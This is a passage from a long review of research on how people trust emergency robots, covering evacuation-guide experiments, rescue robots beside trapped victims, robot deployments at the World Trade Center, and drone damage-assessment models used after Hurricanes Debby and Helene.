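A more recent study, *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), found no such effect among 135 people in a laboratory simulation of drone warfare. In each of 12 rounds, the volunteers saw eight images of possible targets for about two-thirds of a second each, marked as containing either enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its mark, and the volunteer had to recall its mark. A robot agreed or disagreed, and the volunteer could change the answer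 before deciding whether to fire a missile. The robot had said it could make mistakes, but the volunteers did not know its advice was random.

When the robot disagreed, the volunteers changed their identification 58% of the time, and their accuracy in those cases fell from 72% to 54%. In a second experiment, 423 people online changed their identification 67% of the time, and their accuracy fell from 65% to 41%. A robot in the room had no more influence than one projected on a screen. People changed their identification in 65% of disagreements even with a plain machine that gave its answer in a text box. Physical presence may matter more when a robot asks someone to do something than when it offers information, which would make these results compatible with those of Bainbridge and colleagues.

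Volunteers who thought the robot was more intelligent were more likely to adopt its answer. Holbrook and colleagues conclude that people deferred at least partly because they thought the robot was competent, and not just to conform or obey. People also deferred more when they were less sure of their own answers. In the laboratory, those who switched had rated their initial confidence at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who didn't.

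When a task has two possible answers and the robot's mistakes are independent of the person's, switching to the robot's answer after a disagreement improves accuracy only if the robot is right more often than the person. The laboratory volunteers were right 72% of the time on their own and the robot was right half the time, so they should have ignored it. They could not know this because nobody told them which answers were correct. In the online experiment, people rated the robot as better at the task than they were. They overtrusted the robot partly because they had too little confidence in their own memory.

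People may be less willing to defer to a robot on moral questions. In *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), a field study of AI advice on ethical military decisions, participants often objected that a computer program could not understand morality, and none said they had followed the robot's advice blindly. These are self-reports, however, and people who defer to a machine may not recognise or admit it.

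### Was it irrational to follow?

A person who had good reason to trust a robot beforehand can rationally follow it even after seeing it fail. Some models of trust represent a person's belief about a robot's reliability as a beta distribution, as if the person had already seen it succeed *a* times and fail *b* times. The estimated reliability is a/(a + b), and each new success or failure adds one to *a* or *b*. For a given estimate, a larger a + b means the person holds the belief more firmly, so a single failure lowers it less.

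In this invented example, two evacuees both think that a guide robot is right 90% of the time. One holds this belief as firmly as if it came from ten observations, with nine successes and one failure. The other's belief is worth only two observations, or 1.8 successes and 0.2 failures. The robot then fails once:

- Belief worth ten observations: 9 / (10 + 1) = 82%
- Belief worth two observations: 1.8 / (2 + 1) = 60%

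If both evacuees have an 80% chance of finding a safe route alone, and a wrong route does the same harm whoever chooses it, the evacuee with the firmer belief should still follow the robot and the other should not. A 90% belief stays at or above 80% after one failure if it carries as much weight as at least eight observations. Someone who assumes that engineers have tested an emergency robot thoroughly could reasonably hold such a belief before meeting one.

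The type of failure also matters. The 13 volunteers in the main smoke study who saw a failure had watched the robot struggle to find a meeting room, not an exit. Suppose the evacuee with the weaker belief counts this detour as only 0.25 of a failure, because it is weaker evidence about the robot's ability to find exits than a wrong exit would be. The estimate then falls to 1.8/2.25, or 80%, so even a weakly held belief could survive the detour.

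The main study does not show whether the volunteers were rational, since people who ignored the robot's record altogether would also have followed it. The 80% threshold may also be too low for someone who has just come in by a door and knows that it leads outside. If that route has a 95% chance of being safe, the evacuee should not follow a 90% reliable robot, even one that has made no mistakes. The volunteers who saw the efficient robot would then have overtrusted it too. But smoke makes the familiar route less certain, and an emergency robot might have information about where the fire is.

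It is harder to excuse following a robot after an experimenter has said that it is broken. This is not just one more failure to average with past successes. The 90% estimate was for a working robot, and the person now has direct evidence that this robot does not work. Suppose that a broken robot points the right way half the time, and that *q* is the probability that it is still broken. The chance that it is right is:

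0.5q + 0.9(1 − q) = 0.9 − 0.4q

Following the robot makes sense only if this is at least 80%, so *q* can be no more than 25%. The person needs a reason to think that this robot is working again, however reliable they believe working robots to be. A volunteer might have thought that someone had repaired it, or that the announcement was part of the test. Without such a reason, following it was a mistake, even if it happened to point to a real exit.

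### What 42 volunteers can show

The smoke experiment was too small to distinguish between these explanations, and the researchers did not test them separately. They did not, for example, compare robots with and without an emergency sign, or point out the other exit to only half of the volunteers. The evidence for each explanation comes mainly from what people said after following the robot.

Most of the volunteers were college students, who may be more comfortable with robots and more used to taking part in research than the general public. Unlike many evacuees, they also had no children or frail relatives to look after. Wagner also points out that in university experiments, word of a fake emergency can spread quickly among potential subjects.

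Later work suggests that people other than students will also follow a robot. Nayyar and colleagues recruited 14 people aged 20 to 65 for an in-person evacuation with smoke alarms. A remotely controlled robot led them toward a more distant and unfamiliar exit, and 12 followed it. Holbrook and colleagues found at least as much deference in their more varied online sample as among the university volunteers. Neither study tested whether people keep following a guide robot after it makes a mistake, so that finding, the most surprising from the smoke experiment, still depends on the original sample.

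### When a crowd runs the other way

The strongest evidence that people will ignore a guide robot comes from Nayyar and Wagner's *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2019). They recruited 480 people online for an evacuation from a simulated office. A robot led each person to a meeting room, either directly or after driving in a figure of eight around an office. An emergency then began, and each person had 40 seconds to find an exit. The robot directed people to the right. In half of the conditions, a crowd of simulated people ran to the left. Both exits were out of sight and equally far away.

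The researchers also compared two ways of guiding people. In shepherding, one robot leads evacuees all the way to the exit. In a handoff, robots stand at junctions and each points to the next robot or the exit. The table shows the percentage of people who followed the robot's directions, with about 60 people in each condition.

| Guidance and crowd | Robot had made no mistake | Robot had taken a detour |
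|---|---|---|
| Shepherding, no crowd | 75% | 60% |
| Shepherding, crowd going the other way | 45% | 12% |
| Handoff, no crowd | 27% | 19% |
| Handoff, crowd going the other way | 2% | 3% |

With shepherding and no crowd, the robot's detour reduced the share of people who followed it by 15 percentage points, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When the crowd was running the other way, the same detour reduced the share by 33 points, from 45% to 12%, which is very unlikely to be due to chance. The robot's mistake had a much greater effect when people had an obvious alternative. This fits the smoke experiment, where many volunteers did not notice another exit and the robot's mistake had no visible effect.

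A crowd also provides information, as Nayyar and Wagner recognise. The people running may have seen the fire or know the building, in which case it makes sense to follow them instead of a robot that has just got lost. But if they are all copying the first person who ran, a hundred people provide little more evidence than one. They may also block the exit they are running to, so Nayyar and Wagner want robots to draw some people toward other exits. Later experiments tested whether a message could help.

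Boukas and colleagues also reported a figure of 12% in their 2015 experiment with a physical robot and a crowd. The match is probably a coincidence, since their robot had not made a deliberate mistake, but both results suggest that a robot has much less influence in a crowd than with one person in a corridor.

Other people sometimes make a robot more persuasive. Groups at the dormitory were far more likely than individuals to let the plain robot in. In the library, both pairs of friends took an unlabelled package into a private common room, while only two of 11 people who were alone did. These groups decided together how to respond to the robot, whereas the crowd in the evacuation simulation had already chosen a different direction.

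The results from simulated and real buildings conflict even more for handoff. The robot in the smoke experiment stood still and pointed, much like a handoff robot, and everyone in the main study followed it. In the simulation, only 27% followed the pointing robots when there was no crowd and no earlier mistake. This may be because the first simulated robot pointed to another robot at the far end of a corridor, while the robot in the smoke pointed toward an exit. Wagner notes that people may become confused if they cannot see the next robot. A lit robot may also stand out more in real smoke than in a clear, simulated corridor.

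Shepherding, the method that people follow more, is harder to build. A shepherding robot can match an evacuee's speed and change the route on the way, but it has to avoid obstacles and check that people are still behind it. When Wagner reviewed the field in 2021, he knew of no shepherding robots outside simulations. Handoff robots only have to reach a fixed position and point the way. Wagner thinks they could suit earthquakes, when travelling far may be difficult, but would be less useful in fires, because smoke could hide one robot from the next.

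Researchers have begun to compare shepherding and handoff in a real building. In the 2023 experiment, 12 of 14 people (86%) followed a shepherd robot that a person controlled remotely. The figure was 75% in the matching simulated condition, but the in-person group was too small to show a real difference. Nayyar and Wagner (2023) report in *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* that nearly seventy people had so far taken part in their in-person tests of the two methods. They also planned to have actors ignore the robot's directions in front of the volunteers, which would help show whether people in a real building abandon a robot as readily as they did on a screen.

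### Robots that keep out of the way

Zhou, Hunt and Bode (2026) argue in *Beyond Collision Avoidance* that legal liability and problems with trust, including overtrust, largely rule out giving robots the authority to guide evacuees. They instead studied how delivery and other service robots that happen to be in a building should behave when people need to get past them.

Their 56 volunteers, aged 18 to 34, played a game in which they escaped from a hotel through a corridor 2.2 metres wide. Each person met four robots, which behaved differently in each of four trials. The volunteers then ranked the behaviours from 1 (best) to 4 (worst):

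| Robots' behaviour | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Moved to the side, using niches in the wall if there were any | 1.29 |
| Moved toward the exit in a line along the wall | 2.25 |
| Stopped where they were | 2.91 |
| Took the shortest path down the middle | 3.55 |

The experiment measured comfort more than trust, because the robots gave no directions to follow. Still, it shows that people judge robots by more than their effect on an escape. When the corridor had niches but the robots moved along the wall without using them, volunteers felt more delayed than they did in a corridor without niches, although their recorded movements did not differ significantly. The effect was small, but Zhou and colleagues suggest that people expected the robots to use the available space and rated them lower when they did not. In the smoke experiment, by contrast, 13 volunteers followed a robot that had actually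 wasted their time.

When robots stopped or drove down the middle of the corridor, volunteers did not feel more delayed if the robots ignored the niches. Zhou and colleagues think people already expected little of these robots. Each volunteer was alone in the corridor with the robots, so the ranking could change in a dense crowd. Without niches, even robots that move to the side take up space that people need to get out.

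## How do trapped and injured people react to a robot that reaches them?

Most of the evidence on these reactions comes from healthy volunteers playing victims. They were calmer with robots that moved and signalled expressively, and felt less safe when a robot drove faster. Unlike an evacuee, someone trapped under a collapsed building has to stay where the robot finds them and may spend hours beside it, perhaps in pain or confused.

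### Hours with a machine

Robin Murphy, a roboticist at Texas A&M University, says in *Emergency Informatics and the Survivor Buddy Project*, a talk from about 2009, that rescuers typically need another 4 to 10 hours to reach a survivor found deep in rubble. She had worked with medical responders since 2002 on what a robot could do for the survivor in that time. *Italy Earthquake*, a post by CRASAR, the rescue-robot centre that Murphy directed, mentions robots that carry tubing to victims to supply water, warm air or liquid medicine.

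Murphy also said in the talk that no rescue robot had yet encountered a survivor. One opportunity came in 2010, when a mine collapse in Chile left 33 miners missing. According to CRASAR's *Chile Mine Disaster, Trapped Victims, and Survivor Buddy* (2010), the borehole was about 3.5 inches wide, but the smallest suitable robots needed 9 inches. CRASAR was still looking for a solution when news came that the miners were alive. It then asked to visit and observe how trapped people react.

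UNITED24 Media's *5 Robots Helping Ukrainian Rescuers Save Lives After Russian Attacks* (November 2026) tells readers that a robot may be among the first rescuers to reach them after a missile strike. The outlet has Ukrainian state backing, and its account comes from Inna Kovtun, who leads the robotics and drone team of Kyiv's emergency service. Kovtun calls robots "a support tool" that will never replace people. Her account is not evidence of victims' trust, because an operator can describe what a robot did but not what the person under the rubble thought of it.

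### Distance, movement and light

Volunteers in early tests kept calling rescue robots "creepy", Murphy says in Live Science's *Behind The Scenes*, an article produced with the US National Science Foundation in about 2010. Most of the robots were black with bright headlights, so in a dark space they dazzled people, who could not see the robots themselves. They also came close without making eye contact. The volunteers reacted strongly even though they were well fed, rested and in the test for only an hour. Murphy expected pain and fear to make the reaction worse, and warned that people may stop following a robot's instructions if it scares or annoys them for long enough. The tests were too short to show whether this happens over ten hours.

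Search robots rarely have faces, so their designers need other ways to make them less alarming, such as body movement, posture, orientation, colour and sound. In *Non-facial/non-verbal methods of affective expression*, Bethel and Murphy (2007) applied guidelines for these five methods to a robot that examines a victim from within about three metres. The guidelines recommend which methods to use in each zone of personal space the robot passes through: social (about 3.7 to 1.2 metres), personal (1.2 to 0.46 metres) and intimate (closer than 0.46 metres).

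By 2009, the researchers had tested the guidelines on 128 volunteers in a dark, cramped mock disaster site, using questionnaires, physiological measurements, observation and interviews. The volunteers were calmer with robots that used these forms of expression than with robots that did not. They also judged robots against the first one they had met. A real victim has probably never met a rescue robot, so an alarming first approach could affect the whole wait for rescue.

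In *Evaluation of Proxemic Scaling Functions for Social Robotics*, Henkel, Bethel and colleagues (2014) had a robot continuously adjust its movements to its distance from the person. The robot converted the distance into a number called a gain, which it used to shape its movements. A linear function changes the gain by the same amount for each half-metre of approach, while a logarithmic function changes it slowly at first and fastest when the robot is close.

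In a mock disaster site, 72 volunteers were more comfortable and less stressed when the robot adjusted its behavior using either of two mathematical functions than when it made no adjustment. They rated the logarithmic version highest for intelligence, likability, submissiveness and awareness of personal space. Slowing down beside a victim could therefore raise trust without making the robot any better at judging injuries or keeping its radio link.

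Clifford Nass, a Stanford researcher who worked with Murphy, told Live Science that a robot expressing concern from 100 feet away would seem insincere. He also suggested that rescue robots move like emergency-room doctors, who hurry without running. Both were design ideas, not experimental results.

### Whether a human is listening

Murphy and Nass began the Survivor Buddy project in 2007 to build a robot head that was not creepy. The head has a screen, microphones and speakers, and fits on a mobile robot. A survivor can use it to video call responders or family, watch television or play music. The idea for the media features came from an earlier mine accident, in which trapped miners asked for an MP3 player because, Murphy said, they were tired of talking to the responders.

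A robot like this can seem like a telephone or a companion. In *Responses to Robot Social Roles and Social Role Framing*, Groom, Srinivasan and colleagues (2011) tested how each impression affects people. Eighty-four US undergraduates watched a news report about a deadly tornado, then imagined being trapped while using an online simulation of Survivor Buddy. The robot entered a dark concrete space, told them rescuers were on their way, offered relaxation videos and examined them for injuries.

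The researchers varied only the robot's wording. In one version, a human controller seemed to speak through the robot. In another, the robot spoke as itself but passed on the controller's messages. In the third, it presented the information as its own. Students then rated their fear and isolation on ten-point scales:

| Who seemed to be speaking | Fear | Isolation |
|---|---|---|
| A human, through the robot | 5.45 | 6.54 |
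| The robot, passing on a human's messages | 4.77 | 7.36 |
| The robot, for itself | 3.86 | 7.48 |

Students were least afraid when the robot spoke for itself. They felt least alone when a human seemed to speak through it, though this result only just reached statistical significance. Groom and colleagues suggest using the human voice when rescuers need detailed cooperation from the victim, and having the robot speak for itself when they fear the victim is going into shock.

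Half of the students received an explanation of the robot's role before the simulation started. All of them then rated how far a human operator was communicating through the robot and making the recommendations. Students who got no explanation barely noticed who was supposed to be speaking. Their average ratings for the three versions were 5.6, 5.5 and 5.4, even though one version opened by stating that the speaker was the robot's controller. Students who got the explanation gave average ratings of 6.2, 6.9 and 3.5, so they could tell the independent robot from the other two. Like the students who got no explanation, a trapped person who hears only a synthetic voice may not know whether a human is speaking through the robot.

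The explanation also made students more likely to take the robot's advice. Six times, the robot said which of two similar relaxation videos people were usually advised to watch, then recommended the other one. Students who had heard the explanation followed the recommendation 3.57 times on average, compared with 3.12 times for the rest. Choosing at random would give an average of 3, so the robot had almost no influence on students who had not heard the explanation. Groom and colleagues treat this compliance as trust, but choosing between two relaxation videos involves no real risk, so the result does not show whether a victim would keep an injured leg still when a robot told them to.

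Field exercises have put a real robot beside a person playing the victim. Murphy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2013), in *Interacting with trapped victims using robots*, placed a small robot next to a victim in a simulated building collapse and watched trained responders use it for triage and monitoring. The responders could always see the victim, but the other channels varied:

- Sound and video in both directions
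- Sound in both directions, with video only from robot to responders
- Video in both directions, without sound
- Video only from robot to responders, without sound

If a robot sends only video, responders can see the victim but cannot answer questions. The victim may not be able to tell this by looking at the robot. Murphy and colleagues concluded that robots need simpler interfaces and need to show their state more clearly.

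Even when the connection works, a victim may not pay attention to the medic speaking through the robot. Henkel, Suarez and colleagues (2016), in *Medical Field Exercise With a Social Telepresence Robot*, observed two exercises in which medical responders spoke through a robot to volunteers playing victims. The volunteers switched easily between treating the robot as a channel to the medic and as a character in its own right. Henkel and colleagues warn that the robot could therefore draw attention away from the medic.

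### Riding on a robot

Injured people depend physically on a robot that carries them, but many trials of such robots have used dummies. The experiments in *ResQbot* (2018) measured the impact on a dummy's head as an operator loaded the dummy onto a robot by remote control. The winning robot in a 2014 European competition dragged its dummy to safety, which would be impractical with real casualties.

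Jordan, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Human Perceptions of a MEDEVAC Robot in a Simulated Evacuation Scenario*, used people instead of a dummy as casualties. The 61 subjects were University of Georgia undergraduates, most of whom took part in pairs. One played a casualty and the other a bystander standing still along the 11-metre route. A wheeled robot with a seat drove past the bystander to the casualty, played a message asking them to sit, and carried them to an ambulance point.

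Each student experienced each of three modes twice. The robot drove itself slowly (0.3 m/s), drove itself fast (0.75 m/s), or moved at 0.5 m/s while a hidden researcher steered it. After each trip, students rated their emotions, how safe they had felt overall and at particular moments, and the robot's social qualities.

Averaged over both groups, students felt safest in the slow mode and least safe in the fast one, a difference of 0.8 points on a five-point scale. The hidden-operator mode fell between the two in both speed and perceived safety, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of human control from the effect of speed. Bystanders clearly felt less safe in the fast mode than with the hidden operator, but casualties' safety ratings for those two modes did not differ significantly. The students did not know about the operator until afterwards, so knowing that a human was in charge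 cannot have affected how safe they felt.

Overall, casualties did not feel worse or less safe than bystanders, or rate the robot's social qualities lower, contrary to what Jordan and colleagues had predicted. When the hidden operator drove, however, casualties reported worse emotions than bystanders, by 0.55 points, and felt less safe at particular moments of the trip. In the fast mode, bystanders felt less safe overall. They could see the robot for the whole trip, while casualties saw it only for the last part of its approach.

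Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi (2025), in *Integrating Perceptions*, describe the same design with the same number of students, apparently a new analysis of the same experiment. They combined the questionnaire answers with sensor data in a safety index:

S = [(d − b − D_min) / (D_max − D_min)]^ρ

Here d is the distance between person and robot, and b is the robot's braking distance, which lowers the index when the two are getting closer. D_min is the smallest acceptable distance, for example 0.46 metres, and D_max is a distance that is certainly safe, for example 3.7 metres. The index ranges from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). The exponent ρ varies by person, and a lower ρ means the person tolerates a closer robot. The researchers chose each student's ρ to best fit the index to that student's safety ratings.

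Casualties tolerated a robot's closeness better than bystanders did, perhaps because they expected it to come and pick them up. The average ρ was 0.29 for casualties and 0.97 for bystanders. When a stationary robot is 2.08 metres away, the expression in brackets equals 0.5, so the index is 0.82 for a person with the casualties' average ρ and 0.51 for one with the bystanders' average.

Casualties tolerated the robot's closeness but rated their safety lower than bystanders did, at an average of 3.85 out of 5 compared with 4.29. Pandey and colleagues report a significant difference between the roles, whereas Jordan and colleagues averaged each person's trips and found no significant difference overall. The significance level Pandey and colleagues report is too strong for an effect of that size among 61 people. They probably counted several measurements from each person separately, which would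 make the difference look more certain than it was.

They also predicted that people would feel safer the second time they experienced a mode. They report that this prediction failed, because the index did not change for bystanders and fell from 0.88 to 0.83 for casualties. But the casualties' own ratings rose from 3.58 to 4.11. If each person had a single ρ for all trips, as the method implies, only distance and speed could change the index between trips. The drop would then come from the robot moving differently, not from casualties feeling less safe. The experiment is therefore poor evidence that riding on a robot again makes people trust it less.

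These casualties were healthy, could seat themselves and knew they were in an experiment. Someone with a broken leg might react differently to a jolt. A slow ride could also feel safer than it is. Over 500 metres, the slow mode would take 28 minutes and the fast mode 11, a difference that could matter to someone bleeding heavily.

### Trust when there is no way out

A trapped person cannot choose whether to have the robot there, so depending on it is not trust in the strict sense. But they can still choose things like whether to answer, keep still, describe an injury accurately or go on tapping on a pipe. Each choice depends on a different belief about the robot, and in each case the person can overestimate or underestimate it.

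| Belief | Danger of believing it wrongly | Danger of doubting it wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| A human can hear me | Reporting an injury to nobody | Staying silent while a medic listens |
| The robot will not hurt me | Keeping still in the path of a faulty machine | Pulling away and making an injury worse |
| The news about the rescue is right | Using up water or no longer signalling | Giving up hope or trying to dig out |

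A trapped person who thinks a human might be listening through a robot may have good reason to talk to it, but not to stop tapping on a pipe. In an invented example, speaking takes one unit of effort and being heard is worth 100 units, so speaking is worthwhile if the chance that someone is listening is above 1%. Tapping also takes one unit of effort, and is worth 100 units if nobody is listening through the robot, so the person should stop tapping only if they are more than 99% sure that someone is. With calibrated trust, a trapped person would usually talk to the robot and keep tapping until someone clearly answered.

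A victim's cooperation also affects how well the robot can do its job. In the DARPA Triage Challenge, a US military research competition, robots must find casualties in mock disasters and assess their vital signs, alertness and injuries. *A Multi-Robot Platform for Robotic Triage Combining Onboard Sensing and Foundation Models* (2025) describes a team of ground and aerial robots built for this task. If a robot assesses alertness partly by whether someone responds, it could misjudge a conscious person who is too frightened or confused to answer.

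### False reassurance

Nass wanted a rescue robot to seem "optimistic—but not overly optimistic". Reassurance can calm people and help them endure the wait, but it can also lead them to make worse decisions. Suppose a trapped person has one litre of water and drinks a quarter of a litre an hour because a robot says rescuers will arrive in four hours. If the rescue takes ten hours, they will have no water for the last six. They may also stop believing the robot after the fourth hour, while they still need to follow its instructions.

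Explaining a robot's role can make people more confident of being rescued without improving their chances. In the Survivor Buddy simulation, students who heard such an explanation rated their confidence at 8.3 out of 10, compared with 7.4 for the others. All the students had been told that rescuers were coming, and the explanation concerned only the robot. Groom and colleagues count the higher confidence as a benefit, but in a real collapse it would be one only if rescuers were on their way.

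A robot can also give people false reassurance without saying anything untrue. If it loses its radio link while playing music stored on board, the person beside it may assume that a medic is still watching. They might mention that their breathing is getting worse and wait for help, even though nobody has heard them.

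## What have responders learned from robots in real disasters?

Responders have mostly used robots in disasters as remotely controlled tools and relied on the people who run them at least as much as on the machines. At the World Trade Center in 2001, search teams wanted robot operators with experience of collapsed buildings. After two hurricanes in 2024, researchers checked every label from their damage-assessment software before emergency managers saw it. Field reports seldom measure trust, so readers have to infer it from records of when responders asked for a robot, walked away from it or acted on what it found.

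### Eight call-outs at the World Trade Center

CRASAR brought robots to the site within six hours of the attack. *Trial by Fire* (Murphy, 2004) describes the first ten days, when there was still a chance of finding survivors. The rubble was burning, and most of the gaps in it were less than a metre wide. Rescuers could see about two metres into a gap with a camera on a pole, while the robots routinely went in 5 to 20 metres. Search teams mainly wanted the robots to find a way down to the basement, where the teams expected any survivors to be.

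Teams called the robots out eight times but used them on only four of those shifts, to examine eight gaps. The robots found several sets of human remains and no survivors. Rescue teams themselves often spent a whole 12-hour shift waiting for permission to go onto the pile, so distrust was not the main reason the robots were used so little. Murphy still thinks the teams probably used them too little, partly because nobody had heard of them. Many teams mistook them for the much larger machines that bomb squads use, which is an unusual form of undertrust.

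Other refusals are harder to judge. Federal search teams turned down the Packbot, a tracked robot that moved better in large spaces, because it was obviously an early prototype. They may have been right, since it could not get all the way up a muddy staircase when its crew tried it unofficially in damaged buildings nearby. Rescuers also walked away several times because robots took too long to start. The crews began leaving the robots switched on, and cut the time between a request and the first picture to under two minutes.

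The search teams also judged the robots' operators. They preferred people who had worked in collapsed buildings, and operators with no field experience did not go onto the rubble. A newcomer would have needed supervision, which would have taken rescuers away from the search.

The robots provided their most useful information when one of them drove from street level down into a boiler room. On the way back, its tether caught on steel reinforcing bars. Its video had already shown a promising space, so rescuers immediately propped up the opening, went in, and collected the robot as they passed. They treated the video as reason enough to risk entering, then searched the space themselves.

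### How often the robots and operators failed

Robots at the World Trade Center spent an average of 6 minutes 44 seconds in a gap. Researchers later analysed video from these runs, which they call drops. The headlight figure covers only the Inuktun robots, the shoebox-sized crawlers that did most of the work.

| What happened | How often |
|---|---|
| Something blocked the camera's view | 18% of a run, on average |
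| The crew pulled the tether to stop it tangling | 7.75 times per drop |
| The crew used the tether to help the robot climb or go deeper | 9.25 times per drop |
| The operator adjusted the headlights to no effect | About 10% of running time |
| The robot was stuck on rubble or in the wrong shape | 8.9% of running time |
| The robot hit something | 0.25 times per drop |

Each small robot needed two people, one to drive it and one to handle the tether. The tether handler stepped in 17 times per drop, or about every 24 seconds. Some operators kept adjusting the headlights even though they knew the camera corrected its own brightness. They told the researchers they were trying anything to get a better view.

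On one shift with a Virginia team, two robots broke down in the same gap, one after the other, each after about six and a half minutes. The crew fetched a third robot and used its parts to repair both. The Solem, the only wireless robot they sent into the rubble, lost radio contact seven minutes into its run. Its safety rope broke when the crew tried to pull it out, and they never got the robot back.

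CRASAR's *Anniversary of 9/11 and human-robot interaction* (2012) concludes from the World Trade Center response that the robots were physically good enough and that human-robot interaction most needed improvement. The 2004 account is more critical of the hardware and stresses the need for mechanically better robots. Both call acceptance by rescuers or better teamwork with them essential, but acceptance is a weak measure of success because rescuers can accept a robot that misses people if nobody finds out what it missed.

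### The remains that nobody saw

During one run at the World Trade Center, a robot filmed the inside of a hollow steel beam that contained a torso, a head and a hand. Many search team members watched the video, some of it repeatedly, but identified only the torso. Firefighters in Florida noticed the head and the hand when they later reviewed the tapes.

The robot's camera had captured the remains, but the people watching missed them. They were exhausted, and burnt remains are hard to distinguish from grey debris. Murphy points out that nobody can say how often this happened, because nobody knows what was in the other gaps. The same mistake with a survivor would have been disastrous. A commander who accepts a report that a robot found nobody in a gap is therefore trusting the camera, the driver and whoever watched the screen.

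Robot operators know how little they can see. *Moonlight in Miami* (Burke, Murphy and colleagues, 2004) reports on five operators in a search-and-rescue drill with working equipment and no real victims. The operators spent significantly more time working out the state of the robot and its surroundings than driving it. They had trouble fitting the robot's view into their picture of the whole site, so they asked teammates for help and talked to people who could see the site directly. Burke concluded that searching with a robot is a job for a team, with the operator as one member.

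Murphy and Casper (2002) found in *Human-Robot Interactions in Robot-Assisted Urban Search and Rescue* that errors in controlling robots were more common than errors in deciding where to use them. If that holds generally, a commander who has chosen a sensible task for a robot still has to consider how skilled its operator is.

### Damage maps after Hurricanes Debby and Helene

Emergency agencies have flown small drones at more than a dozen disasters since then, including the 2021 condominium collapse in Surfside, Florida. The drones collect far more pictures than anyone can look at. At recent disasters, teams delivered between 47 and 369 gigabytes a day. The State of Florida used machine learning to sort through drone images after Hurricane Debby in August 2024 and the much stronger Hurricane Helene that September. Manzini, Perali and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Research Directions*,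 call this the first known use of such a system on drone images in a real disaster response.

Mapping software stitches the drone's photographs into one large image in which every pixel has a latitude and longitude. A second file contains the outlines of buildings that stood before the storm. The model assigns each pixel a damage class, then adds up the pixels inside each outline to give the building a single label, such as "no damage", "minor damage" or "destroyed".

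Manzini, Perali and Murphy (2025), in *Deploying Rapid Damage Assessments from sUAS Imagery for Disaster Response*, tested eight models on 4,092 buildings from four disasters that the models had not seen in training. The model they chose had the highest macro F1 score, 0.554. Macro F1 combines, for each damage class, the share of the model's labels that are right with the share of real cases it finds, and averages the results. Random labels scored 0.175 and a perfect model would score 1, so the chosen model was much better than guessing but still made many mistakes.

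At the two hurricanes, the system assessed 415 buildings in about 18 minutes. But the images took about a day to reach the researchers, who ran the model far from the disaster, because field teams had only limited wireless connections and more urgent uses for them. In one case, someone carried the finished map to the emergency managers by hand, and the researchers could not run the model on it until the drone teams had gone home. The system was meant to give managers an answer at least a day earlier than they would get by inspecting the pictures themselves, and the slow connections eliminated most of that advantage.

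For Hurricane Debby, the researchers supplied the results as maps with coloured outlines, files for mapping software, and charts showing the number of buildings in each class and the model's confidence. The emergency operations centre had one mapping specialist, who was soon overloaded, and few other people could read the files, so managers asked for something simpler. By Hurricane Helene, the researchers were also sending spreadsheets and PDFs with street addresses, which anyone could open.

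### How the errors came to light

The weak wireless connection led to the worst error at Helene. The field team shrank its pictures of the coastal community of Dekle Beach to get them to managers quickly. Each pixel then covered about 25 centimetres of ground, compared with 1.65 centimetres in pictures from the town of Mayo. People could still use the smaller pictures, but the model had been trained on much sharper ones. The researchers judged its labels for Dekle Beach invalid and did not send them out.

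They measured the problem only after the drone teams had left, when they received the full-size pictures. The labels from the small and full-size versions disagreed for 82.6% of the buildings. Two sets of labels assigned at random from five equally common classes would disagree 80% of the time. Managers could therefore learn almost nothing from the shrunken images' labels about how the model would have labeled the full-size images.

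Another error came from building outlines that did not line up with the drone images, so the model labelled areas that were partly garden or road. The researchers corrected 46 outlines at Dekle Beach by hand, and 39.1% of the model's labels changed as a result. In one example from a Pennsylvania neighbourhood, photographed from a crewed aircraft after Debby's remnants flooded it, six of seven labels changed when the outlines shifted.

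In the later paper, Manzini and colleagues describe the 39.1% as a loss of performance, which the evidence doesn't establish. The model may have been wrong both times, so a difference between the two sets of labels doesn't show that one was more accurate. In their own tests, misaligned outlines lowered the model's score only from 0.554 to 0.524. The outlines at Dekle Beach may have been more misaligned than those in the tests, but nobody checked either set of labels against an inspection on the ground.

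The researchers, not the emergency managers, found these errors, because they inspected all of the output before releasing it and knew what bad output looked like. A manager who received the Dekle Beach labels would have seen a normal-looking map, with nothing to show that the model's input images were barely usable. The count of 415 buildings appears to include some at Dekle Beach, so it is the number the model processed, and managers received labels for fewer.

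Managers at Debby and Helene were therefore relying on a small research team as much as on a model. The team kept bad labels from reaching them, but Manzini and colleagues say this arrangement cannot continue because the researchers will not be available at every disaster. They want future versions of the model to warn people when it is likely to be wrong. They also acknowledge that they have no meaningful measurements of whether the system helped anyone. In the earlier paper, they concluded that such systems are valuable and nearly ready for adoption, but they based this on the system having run and on agencies' interest in it.

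### Which labels people checked

The same project used a similar model to find blocked roads after both storms. *A Benchmark Dataset for Spatially Aligned Road Damage Assessment* (2025) reports how people in the field used the model, which few accounts of deployed robots do. They inspected signs of damage at once but largely ignored labels that marked a road as clear, and they tolerated false alarms far better than missed damage.

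This is sensible if checking takes little effort. The people in Florida routinely looked at the picture when the model reported a fallen tree, so they could correct false reports. They had no routine for checking roads it marked as clear, so an ambulance crew may be the first to find a tree the model missed. Whether they overtrusted the model depends on how they used the "clear" labels. Someone who ignores the label and plans as if the road's condition were unknown loses nothing if it is wrong, but someone who skips the road because the map shows no damage there is relying on the model without having decided to.

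Few people seem to have asked how often the model was wrong. The researchers gave some informal training to Florida agencies during the storms, and later trained 91 emergency workers from 57 agencies. The course covered the system's limits and which way it tends to err. Only one audience question was about how well the model performed. The others were about file formats and whether the results would fit into existing work. Of the 21 who answered a survey afterwards, nine expected to use the system in the 2025 hurricane season, 11 said maybe and one said no.

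This could be early overtrust, since people who do not ask about errors cannot allow for them. But the trainees knew that specialists had checked the output, and they may have assumed, correctly at the time, that the specialists were responsible for its accuracy. That assumption will no longer be safe once agencies run the model on their own.

### New York: a robot in the collapsed garage

The Fire Department of New York (FDNY) began with drones. According to ASIS's *Flying Over Fire* (2018), it ran a six-month pilot in which, one official said, "we've made a ton of mistakes". Satellite positioning was a particular problem because signals bounce off tall buildings, which can pull a drone out of place. The FDNY chose a drone on a thin tether and had flown it at 26 fires by December 2017. The drone sent video to the incident commander, who could compare the view from above with reports from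 crews inside.

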